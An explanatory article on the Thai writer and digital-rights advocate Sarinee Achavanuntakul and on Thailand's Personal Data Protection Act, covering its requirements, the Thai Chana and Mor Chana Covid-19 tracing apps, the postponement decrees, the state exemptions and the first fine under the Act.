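# Sarinee Achavanuntakul on data governance and Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act

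## Sarinee Achavanuntakul and the 2019 data protection law

Sarinee Achavanuntakul is a Thai writer, translator and researcher, and a co-founder of Thai Netizen Network, a Bangkok group that campaigns for digital rights. Most of her published work concerns finance and sustainable business, but she has also taken a public part in arguments over what the Thai state may collect about its citizens. Her yardstick in those arguments is the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), Thailand's first general data protection law. Thailand's legislature passed it in 2019 and, after postponements, it became fully enforceable on 1 June 2022. (Thais go by their given names, hence "Sarinee" from here on.)

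### A financier who took up digital rights

Sarinee studied economics at Harvard, took a master's degree in business administration at New York University and spent almost a decade in investment banking, according to *Sarinee Achavanuntakul*, a short profile in Koktail Magazine. She then left to write, and her blog, Fringer, grew into columns and books. She has written or translated more than 60 books since 2006, according to *Sarinee Achavanuntakul*, her page on the publishing platform Issuu. In September 2011 she and a group of veteran investigative journalists launched ThaiPublica, an online news organisation. Two years later she co-founded Sal Forest, a company that researches sustainable business.

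Unlocking Capital for Sustainability's speaker biography, *Sarinee Achavanuntakul*, with figures from October 2024, credits her with over 35 research projects since 2013 and with human rights risk assessments for several large Thai conglomerates. She also co-founded Fair Finance Thailand, a coalition that assesses the sustainability policies of the country's largest banks, and founded Climate Finance Network Thailand in early 2024.

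Her climate finance work has little bearing on personal data. Her finance training and journalism are more relevant because they involve reading what institutions disclose about themselves. Prachatai's collected coverage, *Sarinee Achavanuntakul*, includes her observations on the 2011 annual report of the Crown Property Bureau, which managed the monarchy's assets. Human rights risk assessment is more relevant still, because the assessor has to work out whom a company's activities could harm.

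Her strongest credential on data is her connection to Thai Netizen Network. According to OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, the group dates to December 2008 and privacy is one of its five themes. Its members have researched the privacy policies and security measures of Thai online services. Thai Netizen Network and Privacy International submitted *The Right to Privacy in Thailand* (2015) to the UN Human Rights Council before a review of the country.

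Sarinee and two others, the director of the legal group iLaw and a television host, sued the Royal Thai Army over online "information operations" that they said had targeted them in 2021. Prachatai reported that the Administrative Court dismissed the case on 30 October 2025. The judges accepted as genuine the plaintiffs' documents, which the Army had called fake, and said that such operations against a country's own citizens are unlawful. But they found that the Army's units had done only public relations work, that nobody had traced the hostile accounts to the Army, and that the Army may collect what people post publicly on social media.

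In 2023 the energy company Gulf sued her for defamation over a Facebook post about a power contract and demanded 100 million baht, about $2.7 million, before the two sides settled, according to Scholars at Risk (2023). This was her other well-known lawsuit, and it was unrelated to data.

None of these biographies mentions legal training. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sarinee Achavanuntakul* lists her expertise as economy, sustainable finance and corporate governance. In May 2020, when she questioned the government's check-in platform Thai Chana, the Bangkok Tribune's *Getting to know Thai Chana platform* called her an "ICT and economist scholar". She writes as a researcher and advocate, and her remarks on the PDPA carry weight as policy criticism, but judging how a court might rule requires reading the Act itself.

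### The draft of 2015

Her involvement with data protection legislation began four years before the Act. In January 2015 the military government announced ten internet-related bills. Global Voices' *Thailand's Digital Economy Bills Could Worsen Media Repression* (2015) lists a Personal Data Protection Bill and a Cybersecurity Bill among them. Thai Netizen Network started a petition, which Prachatai (2015), a Thai non-profit news outlet, printed in full. One complaint concerned the committee that would oversee data protection. The drafters had cut its three seats for consumer rights representatives and added two for national security. They had also given it the same secretariat as the national cybersecurity committee, which the petitioners saw as a conflict of interest.

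Prachatai reported that the petition drew 20,828 names in about a month. Sarinee, as president of the foundation behind the network, joined three other organisations in delivering an open letter. According to Prachatai, she told representatives of the junta-appointed parliament that the bills would gravely affect citizens' rights and liberties, and asked them to deliberate carefully and hear public opinion. The network made the harsher charge that these were security bills in disguise. The head of the state's electronic transactions agency denied this but admitted that her team had rushed the drafting and made mistakes.

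The final law differs from that draft on both of the petition's points about the committee. The Government Gazette's *Personal Data Protection Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)* (2019) establishes a Personal Data Protection Committee (PDPC) with its own office. Five officials sit on it by virtue of their posts, including the heads of the Consumer Protection Board and the Rights and Liberties Protection Department, and none of the five comes from a security agency. The permanent secretary of the digital economy ministry is vice-chair. The cabinet appoints the chair and nine expert members from a selection panel's nominees. Asia Society describes a committee of ten with backgrounds that extend to the military, which probably means these ten appointees, so people with security backgrounds could still join by appointment. It is hard to say whether the petition brought about the change.

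### Four notions and one hospital

People arguing about personal data often conflate four things, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. A private hospital in Bangkok keeps its patients' diagnoses in an encrypted database that no one has ever hacked. An insurer asks for a copy, and the hospital sends one.

The hospital's *data security* is excellent. Security means protecting data from loss, alteration and unauthorised access, and here the people with authority over the database opened it themselves.

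*Privacy* is the patient's interest in deciding who knows about her illness. It is older than any rule about databases and covers more, so a nurse who gossips about her in a lift also violates it. The American Bar Association's *Importance of Digital Privacy in Light of Emerging Technology* (2024) notes that people often call it a "gateway" right, because freedoms such as expression, belief and association depend on it. The patient may feel a loss of privacy even if the hospital had a legal right to share her file.

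Whether it had that right is a question of *data protection*, the rules on when an organisation may collect, use and disclose information about identifiable people. *Data governance* is broader still, covering the rules, duties and institutions that determine who may collect, share, use and correct data, and who answers for misuse. LIRNEasia's *Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia* (2025) treats it as the legal frameworks, institutions and practices that structure access to data and its use. It bases the Thai version on the 2017 constitution, which affirms both a right to information and the protection of personal data. In the hospital's case, governance includes who wrote the rule on insurers, who checks that hospitals follow it, and where a patient can complain. It also covers data that isn't about identifiable people, such as the number of beds in each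 province.

### What the Act requires of the hospital

The Government Gazette's unofficial English translation of the act defines personal data as any information relating to a natural person that makes it possible to identify that person, directly or indirectly. The definition excludes information about the dead. A record without a name can still be personal data if an unusual diagnosis and a date of birth together identify one patient.

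Section 26 sets stricter terms for what lawyers usually call sensitive data: race and ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual behaviour, criminal records, health, disability, trade union information, and genetic and biometric data. Everything in the hospital's database is therefore sensitive. The PDPC can add other categories.

The hospital is the *data controller*, the party with the power to decide about collection, use and disclosure. A cloud company that stores the records on the hospital's instructions is a *data processor*. If that company sells copies on its own initiative, it becomes a controller for that use under section 40, with a controller's liabilities.

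A controller needs the person's consent unless the law provides another ground. The conditions for consent are fairly demanding. The controller must ask before or at the time of collection, state the purpose in plain language and keep the request distinct from other matters. It may not make a service conditional on consent to collection that the service does not need. Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, with some exceptions. For ordinary personal data, section 24 offers six alternatives to consent:

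- archives, research or statistics, with safeguards
- preventing danger to someone's life, body or health
- performing a contract with the person
- a task in the public interest, or the exercise of official authority
- legitimate interests of the controller or someone else, unless the person's fundamental rights outweigh them
- compliance with a law

For sensitive data, consent must be explicit and the exceptions are narrower. Controllers cannot rely on legitimate interests. The exceptions still include medical diagnosis and treatment, epidemic control, social security and compensation for road accident victims, if collection is necessary to comply with a law and the controller takes suitable protective measures.

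Two further rules apply whatever the ground. Under *purpose limitation* (section 21), a controller may use data only for the purpose it announced, unless the person consents to a new one or a law permits it. Under *data minimisation* (section 22), it may collect only the data it needs for a lawful purpose.

A hospital can lawfully share a patient's records with an insurer. For example, a patient who claims for a knee operation can give explicit consent for the insurer to see the records of that operation, and the insurer may then collect what it needs to settle the claim. Under section 27, the insurer may not reuse the records for a purpose other than the one it gave the hospital, so it may not use them to price her next policy.

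In the unlawful version, the hospital sends the insurer its whole list of diabetic patients, whose diagnoses it collected without consent under the exception for medical treatment. Section 27 forbids disclosure without consent, except for data that the controller did not need consent to collect. Read literally, that exception covers the diagnoses. On that reading, purpose limitation still bars the disclosure, because the hospital collected the data to treat people, and informing an insurer is a different purpose. The insurer would also be collecting health data from a third party, and sections 25 and 26 require it to have the patients' explicit consent or an exception that fits. A court or the PDPC might well read section 27 more strictly. Still, purpose limitation matters more here than consent does, and it is the rule to check whenever an organisation finds a second use for data it already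 holds.

### Rights, breaches and penalties

Patients can themselves ask the hospital or insurer for a copy of their data, and ask how it obtained any data they did not agree to give. The controller must comply with a valid request within thirty days. Patients can also have errors corrected, restrict the use of their data during a dispute, and in some cases move it to another provider. They can always object to direct marketing, but can object to other uses only under certain conditions. The right to erasure is also limited, since a patient cannot make a hospital delete records it still needs for her medical care.

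Breach notification is a narrow tool. A controller that becomes aware of a breach must tell the PDPC's office without delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. These rules plainly cover theft by hackers, but a hospital that believes its deal with the insurer is lawful will see no breach to report, and its patients may learn of the deal only by asking.

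They can then complain. The PDPC writes the detailed rules, interprets the Act and advises the cabinet on changes, while expert committees that it appoints hear complaints, investigate, mediate and issue orders. These committees also impose the administrative fines, and may begin with a warning. Criminal penalties apply only to a few offences. The Government Gazette text sets these maximums for controllers:

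| Breach | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Failing to give notice of collection, keep records or appoint a required data protection officer | Fine of 1 million baht |
| Breaking purpose limitation or minimisation, lacking a legal ground, poor security, failing to report a breach | Fine of 3 million baht |
| Collecting or disclosing sensitive data unlawfully | Fine of 5 million baht |
| Disclosing sensitive data in breach of section 27 or 28 in a way likely to harm or humiliate someone | Six months in prison, a fine of 500,000 baht, or both |
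| The same breach, for unlawful gain | One year in prison, a fine of 1 million baht, or both |

The literal reading of section 27 affects the possible penalties. A breach of purpose limitation alone would expose the hospital to a fine of up to 3 million baht, with no risk of prison for anyone. If the hospital also broke section 27, the maximum fine is higher and its directors can be personally liable for a crime they ordered. The highest administrative fine is a twentieth of what Gulf demanded from Sarinee over a Facebook post.

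Civil claims could cost a hospital more. It must compensate patients for damage even if it acted neither deliberately nor carelessly, unless one of a few defences, such as force majeure, applies. A court can add punitive damages of up to twice the actual loss. The total could be large if thousands of patients sued, but each would have to show damage and sue within three years of learning about the damage and who was responsible.

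### What came from Europe

Much of this design resembles the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins writes in *Personal Data Protection and Cybersecurity Laws to Encourage Thailand's Digital Transformation* (2021) that, after about a decade of drafting, the public was surprised that the final draft largely adopted the European standards. The Global Legal Post describes alignment with the GDPR as an aim of the Act.

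Asia Society sees the influence above all in the law's reach beyond Thailand's borders. A foreign company with no office in Thailand falls under the PDPA if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. The Act would cover an insurer in Singapore that sells policies to Bangkok patients, even if it kept its servers in Singapore. The motive was partly trade, since Thai companies wanted to keep their access to the European market.

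The borrowing left gaps in the Act's definitions. Asia Society points out that the Act does not make clear whether personal data includes IP addresses and cookie identifiers, which websites use to recognise devices, and does not define anonymised or pseudonymised data. Section 33 refers only to anonymous data "which cannot identify the data subject" and leaves the method to rules that the PDPC may issue. Whether a hospital can sell its records to an insurer after removing the names depends almost entirely on those rules.

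## Three questions for an app that collects personal data

On 17 May 2020, within a year of the Act's passage, the Thai government launched Thai Chana ("Thais win"), a platform that recorded where millions of people shopped and ate. Malls were reopening after the first Covid-19 lockdown, and customers checked in and out of venues by scanning a QR code and giving a phone number. The next day, Time Out named Sarinee as one of many people questioning the platform's transparency and credibility.

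Sarinee asked on Facebook whether the platform was fit for its purpose, whether it complied with privacy by design, and whether it was transparent and accountable enough, according to the Bangkok Tribune. She warned that if the answers for an app were unclear, people should bear in mind that it "may have purposes other than what declared". She also thought the platform was illogical and not quite in line with the PDPA, whose enforcement the government had postponed that same week.

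The newspaper's brief summary of her post explains only privacy by design, which it describes as design "with privacy at its heart", so the fuller definitions below and the verdicts on the platform are not hers. Others were already discussing the criteria. The World Economic Forum's *How to create a trustworthy COVID-19 tracking technology* (2020), published that April, told policymakers to ask about proportionality and privacy by design. Darika Bamrungchok, who runs a digital rights programme in Thailand, argued in EngageMedia's *How Health Security and Individual Privacy Can Go Hand in Hand* that governments should collect only what they need to control the virus, and for a clearly limited time.

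### Fitness for purpose

A tool is fit for its purpose if it does the job its operator gives as the reason for collecting the data. According to the Bangkok Post's *'Thai Chana' fakes phish for user data*, officials gave Thai Chana the jobs of monitoring how crowded venues were and alerting people if a coronavirus patient turned up in a place they had visited.

The crowd count depended on people checking out, and many forgot. In June 2020 the Bangkok Post's *The price of safety* reported that check-outs were about 60% of check-ins on the web version and about 90% in the phone app, which the government had added at the end of May. If 100 people checked in to a shop on the web version and all of them left, only about 60 would check out, and the platform would still show about 40 people inside.

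More generally, if a share *r* of customers check out when they leave:

number shown = people inside + (1 − *r*) × people who have left

The error grows until midnight, when the system checks everyone out. If a shop had a limit of 50 customers, and 20 arrived each hour and stayed just under an hour, 80 people would have left by the fifth hour, 32 of them without checking out. The platform would show 52 people in the shop, which is over the limit, when only 20 were there. If 90% of customers checked out, as app users do, it would show 28, which is tolerable. But in mid-June only 355,000 of the platform's 24 million users, about 1.5%, had the app.

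These are national averages, and some venues surely did better. But the error varies by venue, so customers could not reliably use the display to compare them. A coffee counter with quick turnover would look fuller than a restaurant holding the same number of people.

Contact tracing depends less on check-outs, because a check-in alone places someone at a venue. But if a customer left at half past ten without checking out and later tested positive, she would seem to have stayed until midnight, and officials would have to ask her when she left or treat every later visitor as a possible contact. Wrong phone numbers did more harm, because officials could not call the people who gave them. The Nation's *ThaiChana phone app launched to combat check-out, phishing problems* (2020) reports that the government released the app partly to deal with wrong numbers, fake QR codes and forgotten check-outs.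 The app let people check out after they had gone home, which eventually corrected the count but recorded the wrong leaving time.

So Thai Chana was probably good enough for tracing, though with some wasted effort. It was a poor crowd counter, at least judging by the June figures.

### Privacy by design

Privacy by design means building protection into a system from the start. The designers of a check-in platform have to decide before launch what data to collect, who can link it to a person, and when to delete it.

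Thai Chana recorded less than an app that tracks its users by GPS, since it logged only the places where they scanned a code. But storing a phone number with every venue and time created a central record of each person's outings, and counting visitors doesn't require phone numbers. By June, web users no longer had to give a number at check-in, and app users gave one only when they registered. Either the number at check-in had been unnecessary, or the government had given up some of its ability to reach web users. Either way, the protection came after millions of people had already entered their numbers.

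Somkid Jiranuntarat, the Krungthai Bank adviser in charge of the platform, told the Bangkok Post that the app sent the server only an "anonymous code", so that "we will not know who they are". That is hard to reconcile with the consent terms, which, according to the newspaper, let the Public Health Ministry and its agencies collect, use and disclose phone numbers, places and times. If anyone can connect the code to the number given at registration, the record is still personal data, and "pseudonymised" would be more accurate than "anonymous".

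The government's reply on encryption only partly answers this question. Polawat Witoolkollachit, who supervised technology for the government's Covid-19 centre, called Thai Chana a closed system that outsiders could not access, and the Thai Chana website promised encryption. Such measures secure the data, but as with the hospital's encrypted database, they do not limit what an authorised agency does with the records.

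His reply on retention was better. He said the platform would keep data for 60 days because each generation of infection has a 14-day incubation period and officials wanted to cover the third and fourth generations. Four generations take 56 days, which is close to 60. However, he also said the aim was to trace back at least three or four weeks, and the Bangkok Post gives another reason, a 28-day infection-free period that officials extended to two months for safety. On either of these last two accounts, about half the time might have been enough.

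A fixed limit protects users even if it is longer than necessary, but officials described this one inconsistently. Taweesin Visanuyothin, the centre's spokesman, said that the ministry would erase the data after 60 days "if no infection is reported", and did not say what would happen if one was. Prinya Hom-anek, a cybersecurity specialist on the platform's oversight committee, spoke of making sure that the data was erased once the health crisis was over.

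### Transparency and accountability

A platform is transparent if the person scanning the code can find out what it records, who holds the data, why, and for how long. It is accountable if a specific body answers for misuse and someone outside that body can check on it.

The government did name the parties. The Department of Disease Control was in charge of the data, which makes it the controller under the Act, and Krungthai Bank, whose staff had built the platform, was the processor. But the Bangkok Tribune noted that officials had never said what kinds of data the platform collected. It was also unclear whether people had to take part. A Bangkok Post (2020) editorial on the eve of the launch complained that Polawat had dodged this question on television, saying only that businesses had a duty to get their customers' phone numbers.

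Sources disagree about whether Thai Chana had a privacy policy. Freedom House's *Thailand*, an assessment of internet freedom, says it had none. Chulalongkorn University's *Personal Data Protection for COVID-19 Patients in Sri Lanka and Thailand* cites a 60-day limit from Thai Chana's privacy policy. Perhaps the government published the policy later, or Freedom House did not count the terms of use as a privacy policy.

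Thongrawewong (2021), in *The Protection of Personal Data Subjects from the Covid-19 Preventive Measures*, compared the terms for shopkeepers with Thai and European data protection law. Shopkeepers had to supply details such as their names, national ID numbers and phone numbers. They agreed that the authorities could use this information to set policy, to control Covid-19 "and other communicable diseases", and for the public benefit during the measures and afterwards. New Zealand's equivalent app used business owners' data only to contact them about the scheme.

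The same terms covered the Public Health Ministry, the agencies under it and any other agency the ministry assigned. Polawat had told the public not to worry about officials forwarding data to other agencies. He was talking mainly about customers, but the contract would have surprised a shopkeeper who had heard him.

Thongrawewong concluded that the shopkeepers' consent was invalid. No law directly punished them for staying out of Thai Chana, but joining was a condition of reopening, so they could not refuse without losing business. The Thai Act has no detailed test for free consent, and the study uses one from European guidance, so a Thai court might disagree. The ministry asked for consent even though it might not have needed it, since it could have relied on its public task instead.

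On political use, Taweesin gave a flat assurance that the ministry would use the data only for disease control and that the platform would not serve political purposes. How much such an assurance can be trusted depends largely on the body that can check it. Around the end of May, after the launch, the government set up a data governance committee to audit security and protect privacy. Within weeks Prinya, one of its members, told the Bangkok Post that privacy violations by Thai Chana were "next to nothing". He may well have been right, but he was publicly vouching for a government platform that the government had appointed him to audit.

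### The gambling spam

Late in May, iPhone users complained that they had received gambling advertisements after using Thai Chana. Many suspected a leak of their phone numbers.

The Nation's *"ThaiChana" app not linked to gambling spam, developer and ministry clarify* (2020) carried the official denial on 31 May. Somkid argued that the messages came through Apple's iMessage service, while the app was available only on Android. This rules out the app as the source but not the website, where iPhone users had been entering their numbers for two weeks. Prinya had better evidence, because he had received the same message on a phone he had never used with Thai Chana. The mobile operator AIS (2020) said on the same day that iPhone users in several countries were receiving spam of this kind, which a leak from a Thai check-in platform would not explain. The Bangkok Post reported that the telecoms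 regulator and five mobile operators later confirmed that the advertisements were unrelated to Thai Chana.

The platform was therefore very probably not to blame. Phishing was a separate problem. Criminals set up fake Thai Chana websites and sent text messages urging people to install fake apps. By June the rumour had damaged the platform's reputation. One office worker told the Bangkok Post that she used the website but avoided the app because she did not know what the consequences might be.

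### Hidden purposes or haste

Sarinee warns that a failure to answer these questions may indicate a hidden purpose. The obvious rival explanation is that officials were in a hurry. The Bangkok Tribune reported that the Covid-19 centre decided on a Friday to introduce Thai Chana, and that more than 42,000 venues were using it by that Sunday. A team working that fast might not have written a privacy policy at all. Poor design would also explain much of the failure. The Bangkok Post opinion piece *Build better Covid apps* later called the government's tracing apps weak and often neglected.

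Haste is only a partial excuse, though, because the National Security Council had proposed technological tracking to the cabinet on 28 April, nearly three weeks before the launch.

An unclear answer is weak evidence that a government platform has a hidden purpose if honest officials often give unclear answers too. Suppose that 10 of 100 platforms have a hidden purpose, and that officials answer unclearly about 9 of them. Suppose that officials also answer unclearly about 54 of the other 90, out of haste or incompetence. Then 9 of the 63 platforms with unclear answers, or about 14%, have a hidden purpose, compared with 10% of all platforms.

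The starting figure matters more, and critics had some grounds for concern about it. In its editorial, the Bangkok Post reported fears that the government would use the data for more than Covid-19 tracking, or even sell it, and considered those fears justified by the state's human rights record. In June 2020 a leaked document described a plan to monitor the virus with location data from phone companies. The defence ministry denied the report but confirmed that it had met the major operators about tracking the virus, according to Freedom House. None of this involves Thai Chana's own records, and in its passage on the app Freedom House reports no misuse of them.

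The two explanations should become easier to tell apart over time, because a rushed team can fill the gaps later. The government did fill some by dropping the phone number at check-in and appointing the committee. The broad purposes in the shopkeepers' terms were less reassuring, though they do not quite fit her warning about undeclared purposes, because the agreement stated them. Purpose limitation gives people little protection when a controller declares nearly every use of their data.

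By writing "may", she concedes most of this. She did not accuse the government of spying, and she would not be wrong if Thai Chana turned out to have no hidden purpose. The sentence is therefore weak as a factual claim. It works better as advice on whom to trust, because only the controller knows what it does with the data and can easily say so. Even then, it only helps people decide whom to distrust, since a dishonest operator could publish a model privacy policy and answer all three questions well.

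### Mor Chana, January 2021

Sarinee's three questions were about Thai Chana, and applying them to the government's other tracing app, Mor Chana ("Doctors win"), is an extension that she did not make in that post. Volunteer developers had launched Mor Chana in April 2020 with public and private backing. The government promoted it hard during the second wave of infections the following January. It collected far more than Thai Chana did:

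| | Thai Chana | Mor Chana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data recorded | Venue and time of each scan | Movements, by GPS and Bluetooth |
| Processor | Krungthai Bank | Digital Government Development Agency |
| Recipient | Department of Disease Control | Department of Disease Control |
| Stated retention | 60 days | Until 30 days after the state of emergency ends |

On 7 January Taweesin announced new rules for five high-risk provinces and warned of penalties for people who failed to use the app. The public reacted furiously. Thai PBS World reports complaints that the rule invaded privacy and was unfair to people without smartphones. The government quickly retreated and said the app was voluntary. The Bangkok Tribune's *Use of Mor Chana rises while questions over privacy linger* reports that Taweesin apologised and explained that the penalties applied only to people who deliberately concealed their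 records.

The number of users rose from about 486,000 to 1.68 million within days. Taweesin took this as a sign that people had begun to see the benefits, but fear of punishment is at least as likely a cause. Anyone who signed up believing that the law required it did not consent freely.

On fitness for purpose, Mor Chana had an advantage over Thai Chana because nobody had to remember to check out. But it had too few users. The head of the Digital Government Development Agency said it needed 20 to 30 million, and it had 1.68 million, roughly 2.5% of a population of about 66 million. If those users were spread evenly, both people would have the app in about one in 1,500 chance encounters. With 30 million users, it would be about one in five. Matching users to places that a patient had visited requires only the person at risk to have the app, but it would still have missed more than 97% of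 the population.

The app also depended on officials to enter confirmed cases. Loy Chunpongtong, a retired professor who had advised the project, accused the Department of Disease Control of leaving cases out so that users would keep seeing a reassuring green status. Without those cases, he said in Coconuts' *Thailand's new COVID app?*, Mor Chana would "just be garbage". The department's director said there may have been a misunderstanding and pointed to 4,232 alerts that had gone out. But the app could have sent that many alerts and still missed any cases that officials withheld. If Loy was right, the app failed the first of Sarinee's tests because of missing data rather than surveillance.

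Mor Chana looks worst on privacy by design. Amnesty's Security Lab considered apps that upload location or contact data to a central government database the riskiest kind, the Bangkok Post had earlier reported. Mor Chana sent its users' movements to a server, so it seems to belong in that group. The digital economy minister, Buddhipongse Punnakanta, replied that personal information stayed with users, and the agency said that they registered under an anonymous ID, without a phone number or photograph. But a phone's movements can identify its owner without a name if it spends every night at the same address and every weekday at the same office. Some of the protection came late, as it did with Thai Chana. The developers had encrypted the data, and by mid-January the government had removed some features and stopped asking for personal information at registration, according to Thai PBS World's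 *Row over contact-tracing app threatens to blow hole in Thailand’s COVID defence*.

Accountability weakened in the same month. The launch statement, published by the state company National Telecom, had promised an independent committee to monitor the data and check compliance with the PDPA. On 15 January the volunteers announced that the government had taken full control. The minister gave privacy as one reason, but the change also removed the people outside government who knew the system best. He had already declined to rule out making the app compulsory.

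The launch statement also included a promise to delete all logs immediately after the crisis. The agency's later policy set the deadline at 30 days after the end of the state of emergency. The government had declared the emergency in March 2020 and kept extending it, so it alone decided when the 30 days would begin. A record from April 2020 could therefore still have been on the server in January 2021, nine months later, whereas Thai Chana's limit was 60 days.

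## Postponement, exemptions and enforcement of the law

In the week Sarinee wrote that Thai Chana was not quite in line with the PDPA, the cabinet postponed the Act's main duties for a year. They had been due to take effect ten days after the platform's launch. She seems to have said little in public about the postponement or about data collection by companies. Academics, lawyers and policy researchers argued over both.

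### Two royal decrees

The PDPA appeared in the Royal Gazette in May 2019, but it still could not be enforced in June 2020. If a Bangkok mall had sold a shopper's phone number that month, it would have broken no duty under the Act and faced no penalty, and the shopper would have had no body to hear her complaint.

The government did this by royal decree, which does not need a vote in the legislature. Section 4 of the Act allows such decrees to exempt controllers from all or part of the Act. The cabinet approved the first decree on 19 May 2020, two days after Thai Chana's launch, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Personal Data Protection Act* (2020). It ran from 27 May 2020 to 31 May 2021.

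The decree suspended the rules on consent, notice, legal grounds, people's rights over their data, breach notification, complaints and penalties. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act* (2020) lists the 22 groups of organisations that benefited, which seem to cover almost every controller. They include farms, banks, phone companies, hospitals, schools, charities, government agencies and small firms that fitted no other group.

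The regulator was still supposed to write detailed rules, and controllers still had to secure the data they held. The digital economy ministry set a minimum security standard in July 2020. But with the penalties suspended, apparently nobody could punish a controller under the PDPA for ignoring that standard.

The delay also had a lasting effect through section 95, a grandfather clause that lets controllers go on using data they collected before the main duties took effect. The postponements moved that date, so the clause came to cover two more years of data. It does not cover disclosure, and controllers must keep to the original purpose. But a controller that had announced a very broad purpose, as the Public Health Ministry did in its terms for Thai Chana's shopkeepers, would have little trouble doing so.

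The second decree followed on 8 May 2021 and postponed the main duties to 1 June 2022, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Personal Data Protection Act* (2021). The Prachatai reporter Kritsada Subpawanthanakun calls this a three-year postponement, but that includes the one-year grace period in the original timetable, so the decrees added only two years.

### The case for waiting

In 2020 the government cited the pandemic to justify postponing the Act. A deputy government spokesperson said in Thai Enquirer's *The Prayut government is postponing a law* that enforcing the law while organisations were unready might cause unintended violations and let dishonest people exploit it. Masagee, Suntheeraporn and colleagues (2021) report in *Thailand postpones the implementation of the data protection act* that the ministry cited the pandemic again in 2021 and was especially worried about small firms. Business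 groups had also been lobbying, and the chairman of the Federation of Thai Industries objected that the Act carried prison sentences.

The argument about small firms was reasonable in May 2020, when many had just been through a lockdown, but it doesn't explain why the decree was so broad. A decree for small firms alone would have given them the same relief while still requiring banks, phone companies and government agencies to comply. By 2021 the argument was weaker, because everyone had had two years to prepare.

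The government's other reason was that Thailand had no working regulator. According to the Bangkok Post's *Controversial law on personal data again postponed, for another year*, officials had drafted rules on consent and complaints, but only the PDPC could approve them, and nobody had appointed its 16 members. Enforcing the law without the committee would have been nearly impossible, but the government had caused this problem itself. The first decree had left the committee's creation on schedule, as IAPP's *Thailand approves PDPA delay to 2021* noted, and in April 2021 the digital economy minister acknowledged that the appointments were late.

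Nakorn Serirak, a lecturer at Khon Kaen University who directs the group Privacy Thailand, found the delay suspicious. He asked Subpawanthanakun why officials worried about entrepreneurs rather than the people "whose data is being used and exploited every day". His point is stronger because the state began recording check-ins and phone movements during the pandemic, while the law was delayed.

Trade was the other argument against delay. In April 2022, when business groups wanted three more years, the PDPC's chairman, Thienchai Na Nakhon, said that Thailand would probably face a "tariff wall" if the law were delayed, according to The Nation's *No more delays on personal data protection law enforcement* (2022). This was an exaggeration, because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection and has nothing to do with tariffs. Thienchai also said that Thai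 firms trading with Europe already complied with it. Still, without an enforceable law, Thailand could hardly ask the EU for the recognition that makes such transfers easy.

### The committee and its security expert

The government finally set up the PDPC in January 2022. According to a 2019 memo by the Office of the Council of State, which advises the government on law, a ministry office did the work of the PDPC's office until that office existed, and also stood in for the national cybersecurity committee's staff. In a 2015 petition, Thai Netizen Network had objected to the two bodies sharing a secretariat.

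The petitioners' other fear, about security officials on the committee, also partly came true. One of the appointed experts was Anusit Kunakorn, a former secretary-general of the National Security Council. His field of expertise was protecting "national benefits", a term that Anusit himself could not explain, according to Nakorn.

One member in sixteen cannot decide a vote alone, and someone with a security background may know a good deal about breaches. Nakorn's broader complaint matters more: most of the members were serving or former officials, and the PDPC belongs to a technology ministry. He had proposed an independent body or, failing that, one under the National Human Rights Commission. The PDPC has to investigate and fine other parts of the government that appointed it.

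### What section 4 exempts

Section 4 puts some activities outside the Act altogether. Three of its exemptions favour the state:

- parliament and its committees, when they act within their powers
- courts, the enforcement of judgments and criminal justice
- the operations of agencies responsible for state security, which includes the state's finances, public safety, money laundering, forensic science and cybersecurity

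The security exemption is the widest. It depends on which agency is acting rather than on the type of data, so it is unclear whether it covers only an agency's security work or everything the agency does. If the Army kept a file on Sarinee's Facebook posts, it would probably cite this exemption first in its defence.

The Department of Disease Control would have a weaker claim to an exemption for Thai Chana. Fighting an epidemic arguably protects public safety, but section 26 separately allows the use of sensitive data for epidemic control. That suggests the drafters expected health agencies to fall under the Act.

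The PDPA requires exempt agencies only to secure the data to the official standard. It does not require them to tell people what they collect, limit collection to what they need, or answer requests for a copy.

The state's electronic transactions agency defended section 4 in an October 2019 article, which the government site secnia.go.th republished. The agency acknowledged that academics had criticized the exemptions, but pointed out that the GDPR also excludes security and public safety. The comparison is only partly fair, because European police forces that fall outside the GDPR are subject to a separate directive with its own data protection rules, whereas section 4 replaces the rules it removes with only the security standard.

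The cabinet can also add exemptions by decree, under the same power it used for the postponements. It approved a draft decree for state agencies in July 2022, a month after the Act became fully enforceable. Khemmapat Trisadikoon, a researcher at the Thailand Development Research Institute, criticised the draft in TDRI's *Digital treasure trove threatens privacy* (2023). By then the cabinet had narrowed the draft and added safeguards, but he thought "national security" and "public interests" were still too vague as grounds for exemption. He argued that state agencies run large data-collecting platforms of their own and should have to compensate people whose privacy they violate.

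### What companies collect

Khemmapat focused mainly on companies. Research at his institute found that businesses wrote their privacy policies in confusing legal language. Some websites used "cookie walls", which block visitors until they agree to tracking, and many people clicked yes without understanding what they were agreeing to. It was unclear how the many services bundled in "super apps" shared data with one another. Some platforms gave customers no way to exercise their rights.

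Nakorn thought the training that companies bought during the postponement amounted to "teaching people to violate privacy legally". He may have had in mind advice like that of Tilleke & Gibbins, which told businesses in 2021 to rely where possible on grounds such as contract or legitimate interests instead of consent, because customers can withdraw consent at any time.

That is a sound reading of the Act. Consent given to get past a cookie wall means little anyway. But when a company switches from consent to another legal ground, customers can no longer change their minds by withdrawing their consent.

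Banks may be entirely exempt from the PDPA. Section 4 exempts the National Credit Bureau and its members, which include banks, when they handle data under the credit information law. Nakorn said the lawyers he asked were evenly split on whether this exempts banks from the PDPA. He said all the banks seemed to follow it in practice, but he expected a bank to claim the exemption if anyone sued.

### Fines on companies

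The PDPC's first fine came on 31 July 2024, 26 months after the Act became fully enforceable. According to IAPP's *First fine imposed under Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act*, 23 customers of an online retailer had complained about callers who posed as its employees and knew the customers' names and addresses. Mirandah's *PDPC fines major IT products retailer THB 7 million following data breach* names the retailer as J.I.B. Computer Group. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Fine Imposed Under Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act*, the company held data on more than 100,000 people and had no data protection officer.

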